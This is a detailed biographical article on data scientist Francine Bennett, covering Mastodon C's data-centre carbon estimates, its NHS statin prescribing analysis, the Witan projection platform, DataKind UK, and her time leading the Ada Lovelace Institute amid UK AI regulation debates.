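# Francine Bennett: from data scientist and Mastodon C co-founder to the Ada Lovelace Institute

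## Education, early jobs and the founding of Mastodon C (to mid-2012)

Francine Bennett is a British data scientist. In 2012 she co-founded Mastodon C, a London data science company, and in 2013 she helped found DataKind UK, a charity that lends volunteer data scientists to other charities. She was interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that works to make data and AI serve people and society, from May 2023 to June 2024. She has been on the British Library's board since 1 October 2025.

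Bennett graduated from Oxford in 2002 with a first in mathematics and philosophy, according to the biography in Imperial College London's *Podcast of guest lecture*. Before Mastodon C, she worked at two search companies, as a senior financial analyst at Google and as operations director at Ask.com. The British Library's profile, *Francine Bennett*, describes her as one of Google's early employees. The Cambridge Centre for Science and Policy's profile, also titled *Francine Bennett*, says she analysed big data for search engines, "helping them to turn lots of data into even more money".

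In a December 2024 podcast episode, Infosys' *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility in AI with Francine Bennett* (2024), Bennett called her route "very, very circuitous" and did not suggest that she had planned it. She chose mathematics and philosophy because she found them interesting. Mathematics was the analytical part, while philosophy let her "zoom out" and ask what the work was for. She came to data only afterwards, "as we all started to realize data was very important" and that people could build things with it. The realization that some of those things might do social good came later still.

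Her co-founder, Bruce Durling, had spent years writing data systems for investment banks. He became chief technology officer and Bennett became chief executive. The company gives its founding date as February 2012. On 20 April, its blog post *Week 1 wrap up* (2012) described a startup as a lot of fun but "much more work than having a regular job". Companies House's *MASTODON C LTD* entry lists both founders as directors from 1 May 2012, giving Bennett's occupation as "analyst" and Durling's as "programmer".

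Mastodon C began as a "cleantech" company, meaning one that sells technology to reduce environmental damage. It focused on the electricity that powers cloud computing. Durling also gave talks on the subject, including one titled *Saving the World (from|with) Big Data*.

Mastodon C got early money from Bethnal Green Ventures, a London accelerator for startups with a social or environmental purpose. Accelerators support very young companies, usually in exchange for shares. This one had grown out of a series of hackathons whose projects tended to stall once participants returned to their day jobs. Mastodon C was in its first batch of six, in the summer of 2012, alongside the ethical phone maker Fairphone. Each team got £15,000, three months of shared office space and mentoring, with funds from Nesta, the national endowment for science, technology and the arts, according to Wild Culture's *Bethnal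 Green Ventures* (2013). By 2013 the accelerator was taking 6 percent of the shares in each company it backed. If the first batch had the same terms, the deal valued Mastodon C at £250,000.

The desks were at Campus, Google's London building for startups, so Bennett was working in a Google building again for a few months. Paul Miller, the accelerator's founder, was grateful at the time for Google's contribution. Bennett later sat on the accelerator's board while still running Mastodon C, as the company's *About us* page shows. The British Library's profile describes her board membership in the past tense.

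### Rating a data centre from the outside

Cloud computing means renting someone else's computers over the internet, and for many jobs the customer doesn't need to care which data centre is used. Mastodon C wanted to use that flexibility to cut emissions. Its blog post *Following the moon* (4 February 2012) compared two of Amazon's locations. São Paulo had a very green local grid but daytime highs of 27°C, so server cooling cancelled much of the benefit. Oregon had a middling grid but a February high of only 9°C, and the company judged it often the better choice. Considering only Amazon's and Rackspace's sites, the company estimated that choosing the best location could save about 90 percent of potential emissions in winter and 95 percent in summer.

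Mastodon C could estimate a data centre's carbon emissions from its location, without help from Amazon or Rackspace. The location shows which grid the centre probably uses, and so roughly how much carbon dioxide is emitted for each kilowatt-hour. Most data centres run off the local public grid most of the time, the company explained in *Countries power grids differ wildly in their footprints* (2012), which took its grid figures from AMEE, a British supplier of carbon data. Iceland, Switzerland and Sweden did very well, while Britain was "okayish but not great", about level with the American average. Location also determines the weather, and the outside temperature is a fair guide to how much cooling a data centre needs. Combining the grid's carbon with the extra electricity for cooling gives an estimate in grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which changes with the temperature through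 the day.

In April, Durling was spending twelve hours a day writing the live version in Clojure, a programming language. The company aimed to have a beta running by the following Monday, the start of an event called Big Data Week. Conveniently, Greenpeace published a report on coal-powered clouds that same week. Mastodon C then put the estimates on a public dashboard, which it described on its blog as a way to watch the "horse race between time zones and temperatures". The ratings also advertised the company's service, which let customers send their data jobs through Mastodon C and have it choose where to run them. The company promised lower emissions without higher costs or worse performance.

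HP was also working on this problem. Mastodon C's blog noted its prototype "net zero" data centre, which moved work to the hours when its solar panels were producing power. This meant running more work during the day, although data centres are easier to cool at night.

In a conference keynote in December 2012, transcribed in GreenMonk's *Can we hack open source cloud platforms to help reduce emissions*, an analyst from the firm RedMonk called the dashboard "not great" but "better than nothing", because Mastodon C was guessing its ratings from the location and the local utility. The analyst blamed the cloud operators for the guessing and gave Amazon as an example. Amazon had announced that its Oregon cloud and its cloud for the US government were 100 percent carbon free. When Durling asked about the claim, an Amazon representative replied that the company didn't share any details. Durling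 then asked how anyone could verify it, since there are many ways to claim zero carbon, and got no answer.

That exchange shows why an outside estimate was useful and how it could fail. If Amazon had bought clean power for Oregon, a rating based on the local grid would have been far too harsh, and nobody outside the company could have known.

### The calculation of 11 May 2012

By May, Mastodon C had heard many confident but conflicting claims about what matters most in the footprint of a computing job. On 11 May it published a back-of-envelope calculation to rank the factors. The post is unsigned, so the reasoning is the company's and may or may not be Bennett's own.

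Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computers use. The ideal PUE is 1. At 1.5, for every unit of electricity the computers use, another half unit goes to cooling, lighting and losses.

The company set the footprint of a clean data centre at 1, then estimated how much that footprint grows as each of four factors goes from a good case to a bad one.

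| Factor | Good case | Bad case | Multiplier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building design | PUE of 1.2 | PUE of 1.9 | 1.58 | 13% |
| Occupancy | 100% | 50% | 1.22 | 6% |
| Climate | cold and dry | hot and humid | 2.0 | 20% |
| Power source | Swedish grid | British grid | 8.0 | 61% |

Multiplying the four factors (1.58 × 1.22 × 2.0 × 8.0) gives 30.8, which the company rounded to 30. A job in the worst place therefore has about 30 times the footprint of the same job in the best place.

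The last column takes one more step. You can't split a product into percentages directly, but the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, and a sum does split. The natural logarithms of the four multipliers are about 0.46, 0.20, 0.69 and 2.08, and they add up to 3.43. Divide each by that total and you get the 13, 6, 20 and 61 percent in the table. (The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels in the division.)

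This was good news for Mastodon C, because grid and climate, the two factors it could see from outside, made up 81 percent of the total. The other 19 percent came from building design and occupancy, which only the operator knows. The company concluded that it could rate data centres "without the big providers playing ball".

The company knew that such a convenient result deserved some suspicion. The writer admitted expecting the power source to matter more, and had therefore chosen a mild contrast between Britain and Sweden, because many American regions were dirtier than Britain and Iceland was cleaner than Sweden. The RedMonk keynote reached the same ranking more simply, by multiplying PUE by the carbon intensity of the power supply. An average building (PUE 1.5) on a typical grid at 0.5 kilograms per kilowatt-hour causes 0.75 kilograms for each kilowatt-hour of computing. An efficient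 one (1.2) on coal power at 0.8 causes 0.96. A very inefficient one (3) on a mostly renewable supply at 0.2 causes only 0.6, the least of the three.

So the ranking looks sound, but the percentages are much less certain. The company called its inputs approximations and asked readers for corrections. It read the occupancy multiplier off a chart in a British Computer Society simulator. The 2.0 for climate has no source, only an instruction to "assume massive extra air conditioning load".

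Multiplying the factors also exaggerates the bad case. If the design, occupancy and climate penalties all apply to the same building, its PUE, read literally, is 1.9 × 1.22 × 2.0, or about 4.6. The RedMonk analyst called a data centre at 3.0 "dirty". Capping the three factors together at 3.0 raises power source to 69 percent of the total, so this error understated the share of the factor the company favoured.

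A more basic problem is that the shares describe two imaginary data centres chosen as extremes, not data centres in general. The company's claim that "60% of a bad footprint is down to power source" is based on a share of 61 percent, which comes from the eightfold gap between Sweden and Britain. With the fourfold gap between the dirtiest and cleanest supplies in the RedMonk example, that share falls to about half. For a customer choosing between two grids, one twice as dirty as the other, power source and climate would matter equally, at 34 percent each.

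The May figures are also hard to reconcile with the February advice about Oregon. If the worst climate can at most double a footprint, Oregon has a lower footprint than São Paulo only when its grid is less than twice as carbon-heavy as São Paulo's. That seems unlikely if São Paulo's grid is "very green" and Oregon's is "okayish". The RedMonk analyst pointed out that PacifiCorp, the utility supplying Facebook's data centre in Prineville, Oregon, mined 9.6 million tons of coal a year.

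The sharpest criticism of the ratings came from David Aikema, who had worked on a standard for estimating the emissions of computing, in a reader's comment at GreenMonk (2012). Rackspace's London site scored zero on the dashboard because Rackspace bought renewable energy certificates. Aikema argued that such purchases overstate the benefit because they ignore the cost of integrating renewable energy into the grid. Wind, solar, hydro and geothermal power also have some footprint over the full life of the equipment. Aikema suspected, too, that the grid data behind such estimates were usually annual averages, although a grid's emissions change by the hour. Wind often blows hardest at night, and a fairly clean grid may start up dirtier plants at peak times. If Mastodon C used annual averages, the live part of its ratings was mostly the weather, worth 20 percent in the company's own sum, while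 the 61 percent stayed fixed.

### The 1 percent aim

Mastodon C's stated goal was to help cut global carbon emissions by 1 percent. In the abstract for her Imperial lecture, *Carbon Reductions in Cloud Computing*, Bennett put the annual emissions of data centres at about 75 million tonnes and growing. That was less than 1 percent of the global total, so even eliminating data centre emissions would not have achieved the cut. In 2024 she still listed energy among AI's real problems.

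Bennett's figure of 75 million tonnes for all the world's data centres was far less than 1 percent of global emissions, so even switching them all off would not have met the goal. Wild Culture's article on the accelerator included a forecast that cloud computing would produce 1,034 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2020, around 2 percent of the global total. That implies a total of roughly 52 billion tonnes, 1 percent of which is about 517 million, or seven times Bennett's figure. The 52 billion is a projection for 2020 and includes other greenhouse gases, so it is too high for carbon dioxide in 2012, but the world would have had to emit only 7.5 billion tonnes a year, about a seventh as much, for 75 million to be 1 percent.

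If cloud computing was heading for 2 percent of global emissions, as in the same forecast, halving its footprint would deliver the 1 percent, and Mastodon C was claiming possible savings of 90 percent and more. But going from 75 million tonnes to 1,034 million in eight years would take growth of about 39 percent a year, so the forecast probably covered much more than Bennett's figure did. Even if the forecast was right, halving the footprint would have meant moving a large share of the world's computing to the cleanest grids, and Mastodon C had recommended Iceland, Switzerland and Sweden with the proviso "if you can manage to get servers there".

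The company didn't pursue the goal for long. By late 2012, Bennett and Durling were analysing NHS prescriptions. Bethnal Green Ventures expected its startups' ideas to change, so it chose them more for their teams than for their ideas.

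## Public data and charity work: Mastodon C and DataKind UK (late 2012 to 2020)

By December 2012, Mastodon C had switched from working on carbon ratings to the cost of cholesterol drugs, and had moved into the Open Data Institute (ODI) in Shoreditch, London. The British government had set up the ODI, a non-profit company, to encourage the use of open data, which anyone may download, use and republish for free. The ODI was due to get £10m of public money over five years, and Mastodon C was one of the first four start-ups it took in, according to The Economist's *Beggar thy neighbour* (2012).

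There seems to be no public explanation for the company's change of subject. The two lines of work overlapped for a while. In its 2012 report on the ODI's startups, CMSWire still introduced Mastodon C through its carbon ratings. Paul Miller, whose accelerator had backed the company, came closest to giving a reason. He wrote that the public sector used to pay big consultancies a fortune for this kind of analysis, and that new technology had made it much cheaper. That explains why a small firm might stay in the business, but Miller wrote it after the drugs project had made the news. In both lines of work, though, Mastodon C used public data to estimate something from the outside.

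### Prescribing Analytics

Carl Reynolds, a doctor and co-founder of the startup Open Health Care UK, wrote on the Open Knowledge Foundation's blog that the project began when Bennett emailed him to say she was running tests on the NHS's prescribing data. The NHS was publishing about 11 million rows a month, covering every prescription by a GP (a family doctor) in England. Some people worried privately that the effort to keep the data public would suffer if nobody used it.

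Reynolds suggested looking at blood pressure drugs and copied in Tom Yates and Ben Goldacre, a doctor and writer known for criticising the drugs industry. Goldacre already had an idea for a website showing how much was spent on expensive drugs when equally effective cheaper ones existed. He proposed starting with statins, which lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Bennett did the data analysis and graphics, and the doctors supplied the medical knowledge. Their first version had what Reynolds called a "naughty name", which they dropped as unconstructive. The ODI then offered support, and Durling and several others helped build the final site, Prescribing Analytics.

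According to a Telegraph article reposted by The Living Library, the company joined the ODI in December 2012 and teamed up with Goldacre shortly afterwards. Reynolds's order of events is more likely, because the analysis took eight weeks and The Economist covered it in its 8 December issue.

The researchers compared how much of each area's statin prescribing went to expensive branded drugs. The main branded statin, atorvastatin, had been under patent, so it had no generic copy, and the cheap alternative was a different statin, simvastatin. Under NHS guidelines, doctors were supposed to try simvastatin first unless they had a good clinical reason not to. According to the Open Data Institute, one prescription item could cost as little as 81p for a generic and more than £20 for a drug still under patent.

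Between September 2011 and May 2012, branded drugs made up 35 percent of statin prescriptions in Shropshire and 8 percent in Hardwick, near Derby. Some patients need the more expensive drugs, but it's hard to see why their share would be four times as high in Shropshire. The team estimated that the NHS would have spent over £200m less if every doctor had prescribed cheap statins.

In PharmaTimes' *Open-access Rxing data can save NHS millions* (2013), Bennett said she "wasn't prepared for the extent of the potential savings". The researchers also said they couldn't call the extra spending "waste", because the right prescription is very personal. Miller was less careful and wrote that the NHS was wasting £200m "with no justification other than inertia".

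### Checking the £200m

The ODI also gave an average of £27m a month in potentially unnecessary spending on two branded statins. That comes to £324m over twelve months, but £243m over the nine months that The Economist mentioned, which fits "over £200m" much better.

The figure is therefore more likely to be based on nine months, though the published summaries don't confirm this. The ODI said that over £200m could have been saved if the team had done the research a year earlier, so the figure might instead cover 2012, when the possible saving shrank after atorvastatin's patent ran out in May.

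The size of the dataset is unclear too. The ODI said the team used the "entire prescriptions dataset" of 37 million rows. At 11 million rows a month, that is less than four months of data, while nine months would come to about 99 million rows. The 37 million figure may cover only part of the file.

A later study by academics in Southampton and Portsmouth, *Price versus clinical guidelines in primary care statin prescribing* (Ortiz De Zarate, Mentzakis and colleagues, 2022), offers a check. It took national spending on statins for each year from 2004 to 2018 and calculated what the bill would have been if every patient had taken the most cost-effective statin, meaning simvastatin until May 2012 and atorvastatin afterwards.

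| Year | Spending on statins | Possible saving | Saving as share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | £495m | £390m | 79% |
| 2012 | £318m | £216m | 68% |
| 2013 | £164m | £31m | 19% |

These amounts are in 2018 prices, so they would be somewhat lower in the prices of the time. They support the figure of £27m a month, or £324m a year. The NHS in England spent a little over £400m on statins in 2011–12, and £324m would be about 80 percent of that, almost the same share as the study found for 2011. If "over £200m" was meant as a full year's saving before the patent expired, it was too low.

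But both estimates assume that everyone could switch. Ortiz De Zarate and colleagues call theirs an upper bound, because some patients have side effects or other reasons to stay on their existing drug. In their data, about 7 percent of patients who moved to simvastatin had moved off it within four months, and 12 percent within a year.

The ODI's claim that the results came "from facts, not models" was true of the prescription counts, but the saving was an estimate of what would have happened if doctors had chosen differently. The team also couldn't be as precise as it would have liked because, as The Economist pointed out, the prices that the NHS paid for drugs weren't open data.

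The bigger problem was that by the time the site opened in December 2012, atorvastatin had lost its patent and its price had fallen by 90 percent. Atorvastatin had accounted for about two thirds of the NHS's statin spending in England. The possible saving fell from £390m in 2011 to £31m in 2013, and the end of the patent explains most of that, so little of the fall can be credited to the website. The team's answer was to repeat the exercise for other drugs, and Reynolds said it was discussing a tailored service with several NHS organisations. Mastodon C later listed prescribing analysis for health care providers among its services.

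### Areas or doctors

The published maps showed the local bodies that planned and paid for NHS care, according to the designer's Behance page, *Prescribing Analytics*. The team had also looked at individual GP practices, but Bennett didn't want to invite an "easy and sensational story" in which a doctor with a high share of expensive prescriptions must be a bad person. "We didn't want to create a tabloid story around it", she told an interviewer. She wanted a discussion of how to manage the NHS well. The team also avoided mapping total spending, which would have picked out the places where most people live.

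The later study gives this caution some support. Ortiz De Zarate and colleagues grouped practices by their prescribing in 2003 and found that the large differences between the groups had disappeared by 2007. Practices still differed at any given time, but they moved in and out of cost-effective prescribing. A map of doctors in one year would have singled out some who looked ordinary a few years later. The study also found that doctors responded more to falling prices than to official guidelines.

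Goldacre went on to publish data on individual practices anyway. In 2015 he and colleagues at Oxford launched OpenPrescribing, which lets anyone look up a single practice. A regional NHS network provided £50,000 for the first phase. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Goldacre warned that a practice that prescribes a lot of Valium may be quick to hand it out, or may specialise in patients with substance misuse problems. One of the first six measures compared rosuvastatin with atorvastatin, which had been the expensive choice in Bennett's analysis but was now the cheaper of the two.

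OpenPrescribing also has some evidence of money saved, which is hard to find for Prescribing Analytics. Its researchers estimated that the NHS in England could save up to £410m a year if all GP surgeries matched the best 10 percent on the unit price of each drug. In the first three months of the tool for finding these savings, surgeries that used it saved £243,000 and local commissioning groups saved £1.47m, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenPrescribing*. Together, these savings were under 2 percent of what was possible in three months. OpenPrescribing's *Prescribing across the NHS in England* still put the possible saving on unit prices at £31m for May 2025.

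### Witan and London's population

Mastodon C's next big public project was a forecasting platform called Witan. In *A Next-generation City Modelling Platform is born*, Bennett (June 2015) announced that the company would build a prototype with the Greater London Authority (GLA), London's city-wide government. Innovate UK, the UK government's innovation agency, funded the work. Bennett wanted experts to be able to adjust the equations and assumptions in their models without programming, and policy makers to be able to try out scenarios without touching the equations. She also wanted the public to see what planners had in mind and why. Witan would be open source, so anyone could read and reuse its code.

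The team started with population projections because much of London's other planning depends on them. The GLA's demographers produced projections for individual boroughs on request, using what their manager called an "eclectic mix of Excel workbooks and code" built up over decades. They couldn't keep up and turned down some requests every year (Corr, 2015, *Update on the Witan Project*). Mastodon C's staff interviewed the demographers, mapped their models and translated them for the new platform. Bennett (2015), in *An update on Witan*, promised boroughs their own interface so they wouldn't have to rely on GLA staff.

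Witan went live in early 2016. A borough officer entered the housing the borough expected, and the GLA's model projected the population of each of the borough's wards, the small districts that elect councillors, for every year up to 2041. This took under five minutes. According to Weise (2016), in *33 boroughs, two babies and one city modelling platform*, it had previously taken weeks of specialist staff time and was usually done once a year. A GLA official called the result "excellent & functional, but not sexy".

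The GLA's present instructions illustrate what such housing data involve. The borough enters the net change in the number of homes for each ward and year. It counts 2.5 student rooms as one home, so a block of 250 rooms is entered as 100 homes. A borough that expects no building has to enter a zero. If it leaves the cell blank, the GLA fills in a figure from a 2017 study of land available for housing, and the ward may gain residents on paper from homes that nobody plans to build.

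These details can determine whether a borough gets a new school, because London boroughs apply for school building money using projections of pupil numbers, which depend on the population projections. Six months after the launch, Mastodon C (2016) reported that boroughs were testing different assumptions and that their staff were talking more to their own planning departments. Boroughs now had to choose the future housing figures themselves, which they could previously leave to the GLA. The software also enforced a standard template, which exposed problems with the data.

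The company was reviewing its own product, and it didn't compare any projection with the number of people who later lived in a ward. It said the projections would better reflect each borough's circumstances, which is plausible, since a borough knows its own building sites. But boroughs that choose their own housing figures can pick optimistic ones, and a higher projection makes a stronger case for school funding.

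Mastodon C later sold Witan as a suite of tools for storing, sharing and modelling data, including forecasting demand for special-needs education. A GLA official quoted on the *Witan* product page called the company's technology "a core part" of how London projected its future.

Boroughs no longer seem to run the model themselves. They now fill in a template and email it to the GLA's demography team, which runs the projections and returns them through private web pages. These pages hold results going back to 2019, so the change may have come around then, but there is no public account of when or why it happened. The GLA warns that the team has limited capacity and may not be able to run several scenarios promptly, which is close to the problem that Witan was supposed to solve. Bennett's hope of showing the public what planners had in mind has also gone largely unmet. The GLA publishes its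 standard projections, but it shares a borough's own version only with that borough, which can decide whether to publish it.

In November 2015, while Witan was in development, Bennett joined a new steering group of "digital and data visionaries" advising the national government (Mastodon C, 2015). The other members included Nigel Shadbolt of the ODI, Mustafa Suleyman of Google DeepMind and Fiona Caldicott, who had chaired a national board on the handling of health information. The group was to help the government make more use of data, a service Mastodon C also sold to public bodies.

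### DataKind UK

Bennett's charity work began at about the same time as the prescriptions project. DataKind, an American organisation that matched volunteer data scientists with charities, held its first London event on 28–30 September 2012 (Lake, 2012, *Two charity technology hack days coming up*). Duncan Ross, director of data science for Europe, the Middle East and Africa at the analytics company Teradata, took part. In IT Pro's *Data scientists urged to share their big data skills with UK charities*, he said that charities struggled to get funding for data scientists, while technology companies sent their staff out to "paint walls or dig ditches" as their good deed. He thought they should do what they were good at.

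The idea for a British organisation came from Ross, according to Silicon UK's *Big Data Charity Announces First London Event*. DataKind UK became a company on 26 March 2013, according to Companies House's *DATAKIND (UK) LIMITED* entry, with four directors: Bennett, Ross, Stewart Townsend and Jake Porway, the founder of the American DataKind. It worked closely with the American organisation but ran independently. Ross later chaired the trustees, the unpaid board members who are legally responsible for running a charity. Bennett's part in setting up DataKind UK is less clear, but the Nuffield Foundation's *Four new board members appointed to Ada Lovelace Institute* called her a founding trustee when she joined the institute's board.

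DataKind UK's main event is the DataDive, in which volunteers spend a weekend working on a few charities' data. Over the six to eight weeks beforehand, organisers find out what each charity needs, then clean its data and remove anything that could identify people, according to the University of Southampton's *Charity DataDive with ONS and DataKind UK* (2018).

DataKind UK held its first DataDive on 26–28 July 2013 at Mozilla's London offices. More than 80 volunteers came to work on problems from four organisations, which presented their projects on Friday evening. On Saturday, many volunteers worked for twelve hours, testing ideas and dropping those that the data didn't support. They did more analysis on Sunday and then presented their findings (Alsop, 2013, *Volunteer data scientists help charities learn the value of Big Data*).

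Oxfam brought monthly prices of staple foods in local markets across the developing world. Its researchers wanted to know how much of the price movement was long-term trend, seasonal variation or noise. About 30 volunteers chose the project. One group separated out the trends for different foods and countries, and built a model to predict prices and a tool to view them. Volunteers also estimated how far each year's heaviest rain fell from its usual date and linked the difference to food prices. Others looked for signals about prices on Twitter and in Google searches. In *Creating a splash with Data Diving* (Green, 2013), the Oxfam team called the results "preliminary explorations" and didn't report how well the model predicted prices. Oxfam planned to put the price viewer on its website and look further into rainfall and harvests.

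At a weekend event in June 2014, volunteers helped the hospice charity Shooting Star Chase compare where children's hospices were with where families needed them. According to Prest in *DataKind UK*, they found that a better referral system could save children's hospices around the country up to £90,000, perhaps enough to hire three nurses. At the same event, a team searched Citizens Advice's records on debt and benefits for patterns by place and time, as a first step towards an early warning system for social problems. That work continued after the weekend, and Nesta's *Data for Good* (2015) has a chapter on the resulting dashboard.

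DataKind UK now reports more than 100 projects, 2,200 volunteers and £4.5m worth of donated hours since 2013. That is an average of at most £45,000 of free labour per project, though this figure is little indication of how much the charities benefited.

Bennett stayed on the board for more than seven years and left on 19 November 2020. Ross had resigned three days earlier, on the day that four new directors joined, so the departures look like a planned handover. Bennett had already resigned as a director of Mastodon C on 28 May 2019, seven years after her appointment, according to Companies House, leaving Durling as the only director.

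## From the Ada Lovelace Institute's board to its interim directorship (2019 to June 2024)

Bennett joined the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2019, the year she stepped down as a director of Mastodon C. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that pays for research on education, welfare and justice, had set up the institute in 2018 and promised it £5m over five years. Its partners included the Royal Society, the Wellcome Trust, the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI) and techUK, the technology industry's trade body. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *First board members appointed to lead Ada Lovelace Institute*, the board leads the institute's strategy, helps secure its long-term future and suggests questions for it to investigate.

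Later biographies stretch slightly in calling Bennett a "founder member" or "founding member" of the board, because five people were appointed before her. The Nuffield Foundation chose the first four in December 2018, according to its *Azeem Azhar appointed to the board of Ada Lovelace Institute*. Azhar, a technology investor and writer, became the fifth, and the Ada Lovelace Institute (2019) announced his appointment on 20 March. Bennett joined in a later group of four, with an economist from the consumer organisation Which?, the innovation editor of the Financial Times and a chief superintendent from West Midlands Police. The Nuffield Foundation's announcement of her group is undated but must come from roughly the last nine months of 2019. Still, the foundation had planned from the start to add members that year, so Bennett did belong to the first full board.

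Before becoming interim director, Bennett was vice president of data at Healx, a biotech company that uses AI to find treatments for rare diseases. The institute's biography gives no dates for the job, but Bennett probably held it between leaving Mastodon C and the spring of 2023. Healx mainly looks for existing drugs that might treat a rare disease, using software that searches research papers and medical databases for links between diseases and drugs. Existing drugs have already been through safety tests, which helps when a disease has too few patients to pay for developing a new one.

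Bennett also served on an advisory group for the Gambling Commission, which regulates betting in Great Britain. The institute called the group the "Digital Advisory Board", while the British Library calls it the "Data Advisory Panel", presumably meaning the same body.

### Eight months that became thirteen

On 8 March 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) announced that Bennett would cover for the director, Carly Kind, from May to December. Bennett would run the research programme and lead the institute through its "next phase of growth".

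Kind did not return to the job. On 27 November, Australia's attorney-general named her as the country's Privacy Commissioner, starting on 26 February 2024, according to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC, 2023). The Nuffield Foundation's *Carly Kind will step down as Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute* confirmed that Bennett would stay on during the search for a successor. On 2 April, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced that Gaia Marcus, a former head of the government's national data strategy, would take over as director in June. Bennett then returned to the board.

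### Eighteen recommendations

Bennett had been in charge for about two months when the institute published *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), its main response to the government's plans for AI. Matt Davies wrote the report, with substantial contributions from Michael Birtwistle and Octavia Reeve.

In March 2023, the government had proposed regulating AI without creating a new regulator. It set out five principles, including fairness, transparency and a way to contest decisions, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. At first, regulators would have no legal duty to do so.

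Davies mainly objected that large parts of the economy have no regulator. Nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment, for instance. An uneven mix of bodies monitors schools and the police, and often no regulator directly oversees the government departments that pay benefits or look for tax fraud.

The institute hired a law firm, AWO, to work out what would happen to people in three hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI system sets workers' shifts and causes harm. AWO thought regulators were unlikely to prevent the harm because they lacked information, powers and money. Going to court afterwards would be impractical for most workers. In the second, a lender's software analyses biometric data (measurements of a person's body) to assess a mortgage application. The law was much stronger here, because the Financial Conduct Authority has real powers and an ombudsman settles complaints for free.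 In the third, a government chatbot advises people on benefits. AWO thought a regulator was "very unlikely" to prevent any harm from it.

In the mortgage case, however, AWO judged that the applicant would find it especially hard to discover the harm because the software's reasoning is so opaque. An applicant who doesn't know about the harm wouldn't know to complain to the ombudsman, even though it is free.

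Many of the 18 recommendations are meant to close gaps like these. The institute proposed a trial of an AI ombudsman, which would give people a single place to take complaints and show the government what was going wrong. It also wanted regulators to have a legal duty to consider the five principles and report their progress to Parliament. Without the reporting, a regulator could satisfy the duty by briefly mentioning the principles in a strategy document. In a shorter briefing on the same proposals, it also asked for much more money for regulators. It pointed out that regulating aviation, medicines or nuclear power costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more, and expected AI regulation to need similar funding.

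The institute also asked ministers to rethink a data protection bill then before Parliament. Existing law banned most fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. The bill would lift much of that ban and rely on safeguards such as a right to contest the decision. The institute also recommended clearer law on liability, because large AI developers may be able to push legal risk on to the smaller companies that buy from them, and those buyers are the stronger part of Britain's AI industry.

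The institute was most worried about speed with foundation models, the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build products. Computer Weekly's *‘Significant gaps’ in UK AI regulation, says Ada Lovelace Institute* explained that a fault in one of these models can spread to everything built on it. Most regulators, however, see only the finished product. The institute wanted developers to tell the government when they began training a large new model, and to report on their training data, internal audits and supply chains. This could start with voluntary agreements and become compulsory later. The institute welcomed a recent promise by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to give early access to their models.

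Much of this had public support. In a survey by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 62 percent of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 59 percent wanted a clear way to appeal to a human. When asked who should make sure AI is safe, 41 percent chose an independent regulator, the most popular answer, but among 18- to 24-year-olds, 43 percent chose the companies.

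### The argument about the AI Safety Summit

The seventeenth recommendation concerned the AI Safety Summit, which the government was to hold at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The government wanted to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but the institute wanted "AI safety" to cover much more. Davies listed accidents (such as a self-driving car crash or a hiring system that discriminates), deliberate misuse, damage to jobs or democracy, and harm done in making the technology, such as poor working conditions.

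A week before the summit, Bennett joined a panel at the think tank Chatham House with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of the best-known scientists warning about AI. Bengio argued that frontier risks should be taken seriously. He said AI was getting better at programming and could soon make cyberattacks much easier. It could already help people design toxic chemicals, and it might also destabilise democracy, finance or the job market. He said much of this risk arose because nobody knew how to build an AI system that reliably behaves as its makers intend, and companies were racing each other instead of solving this technical problem.

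Bengio also had practical reasons for starting with the largest models. Training one takes an enormous number of chips, only about three companies could make the chips, and fewer than about five could train the models. A government could therefore keep a register of them, look into a purchase of 20,000 chips and refuse permission if it thought a system unsafe. Bengio conceded that frontier risks were "only part of the picture", but thought that none of the international bodies already working on AI, such as the OECD and UNESCO, was working on safety in this sense.

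The government's reasoning was similar. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* warned that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". The government wanted to understand the most advanced systems first and then use what it learned in regulation. Katie O'Donovan of Google UK added that British regulators were already dealing with the AI in everyday products. That argument was convenient for Google, but it was also a fair reason not to use a short international meeting for the same work.

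Bennett thought the summit's focus was "a bit too narrow". She accepted that Bengio had made "a very good case" and that frontier models were part of safety, but she worried that governments would neglect the algorithms already in people's lives and put off jobs they knew how to do. She said British regulators probably couldn't yet regulate the algorithms in their own fields, and "we should get on with that". She also wanted people from many more countries involved, because someone in Nigeria might see the benefits and harms very differently.

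When an audience member asked what AI's one big risk was, as crashing is for aircraft, Bennett rejected the premise. Even with cars, she said, people want low emissions, good seatbelts and rules on parking as well as no crashes. AI has far more uses than a car, so she argued that no single rule or measure of harm would be enough. She hoped the summit would start work on common ways to test AI before release and monitor it afterwards.

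The comparison works well for everyday AI, but less well for Bengio's worst cases. Countries built up their road rules over decades, often after accidents. No single crash was bad enough to stop them learning from it, but a biological weapon might be.

Bennett said that she and Bengio would probably want much the same outcomes, and that everyday and catastrophic risks were "very intertwined". The July report had also argued that both kinds of risk call for regulators who can look closely at AI developers. Some measures do address both. The institute and Bengio both wanted the government to track the computing power that goes into AI, and developers to face clearer liability. But other measures mainly address one kind of risk. An ombudsman for people refused a mortgage does little to prevent a cyberattack, and licensing the training of giant models doesn't help a warehouse worker whose shifts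 are set by a much simpler program. Ministers had limited time and money, so they still had to choose what to do first.

Bennett attended the summit. On its first day, the institute and 11 other organisations and experts signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which called on governments to enforce existing laws and regulate the AI already in use. They argued that there was a decade of evidence of harm, including discrimination and breaches of privacy, and that countries without the institutions to handle current problems would be unprepared for future ones. They also said that "companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework". One signatory was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, so the criticism didn't come only from people who doubted such risks.

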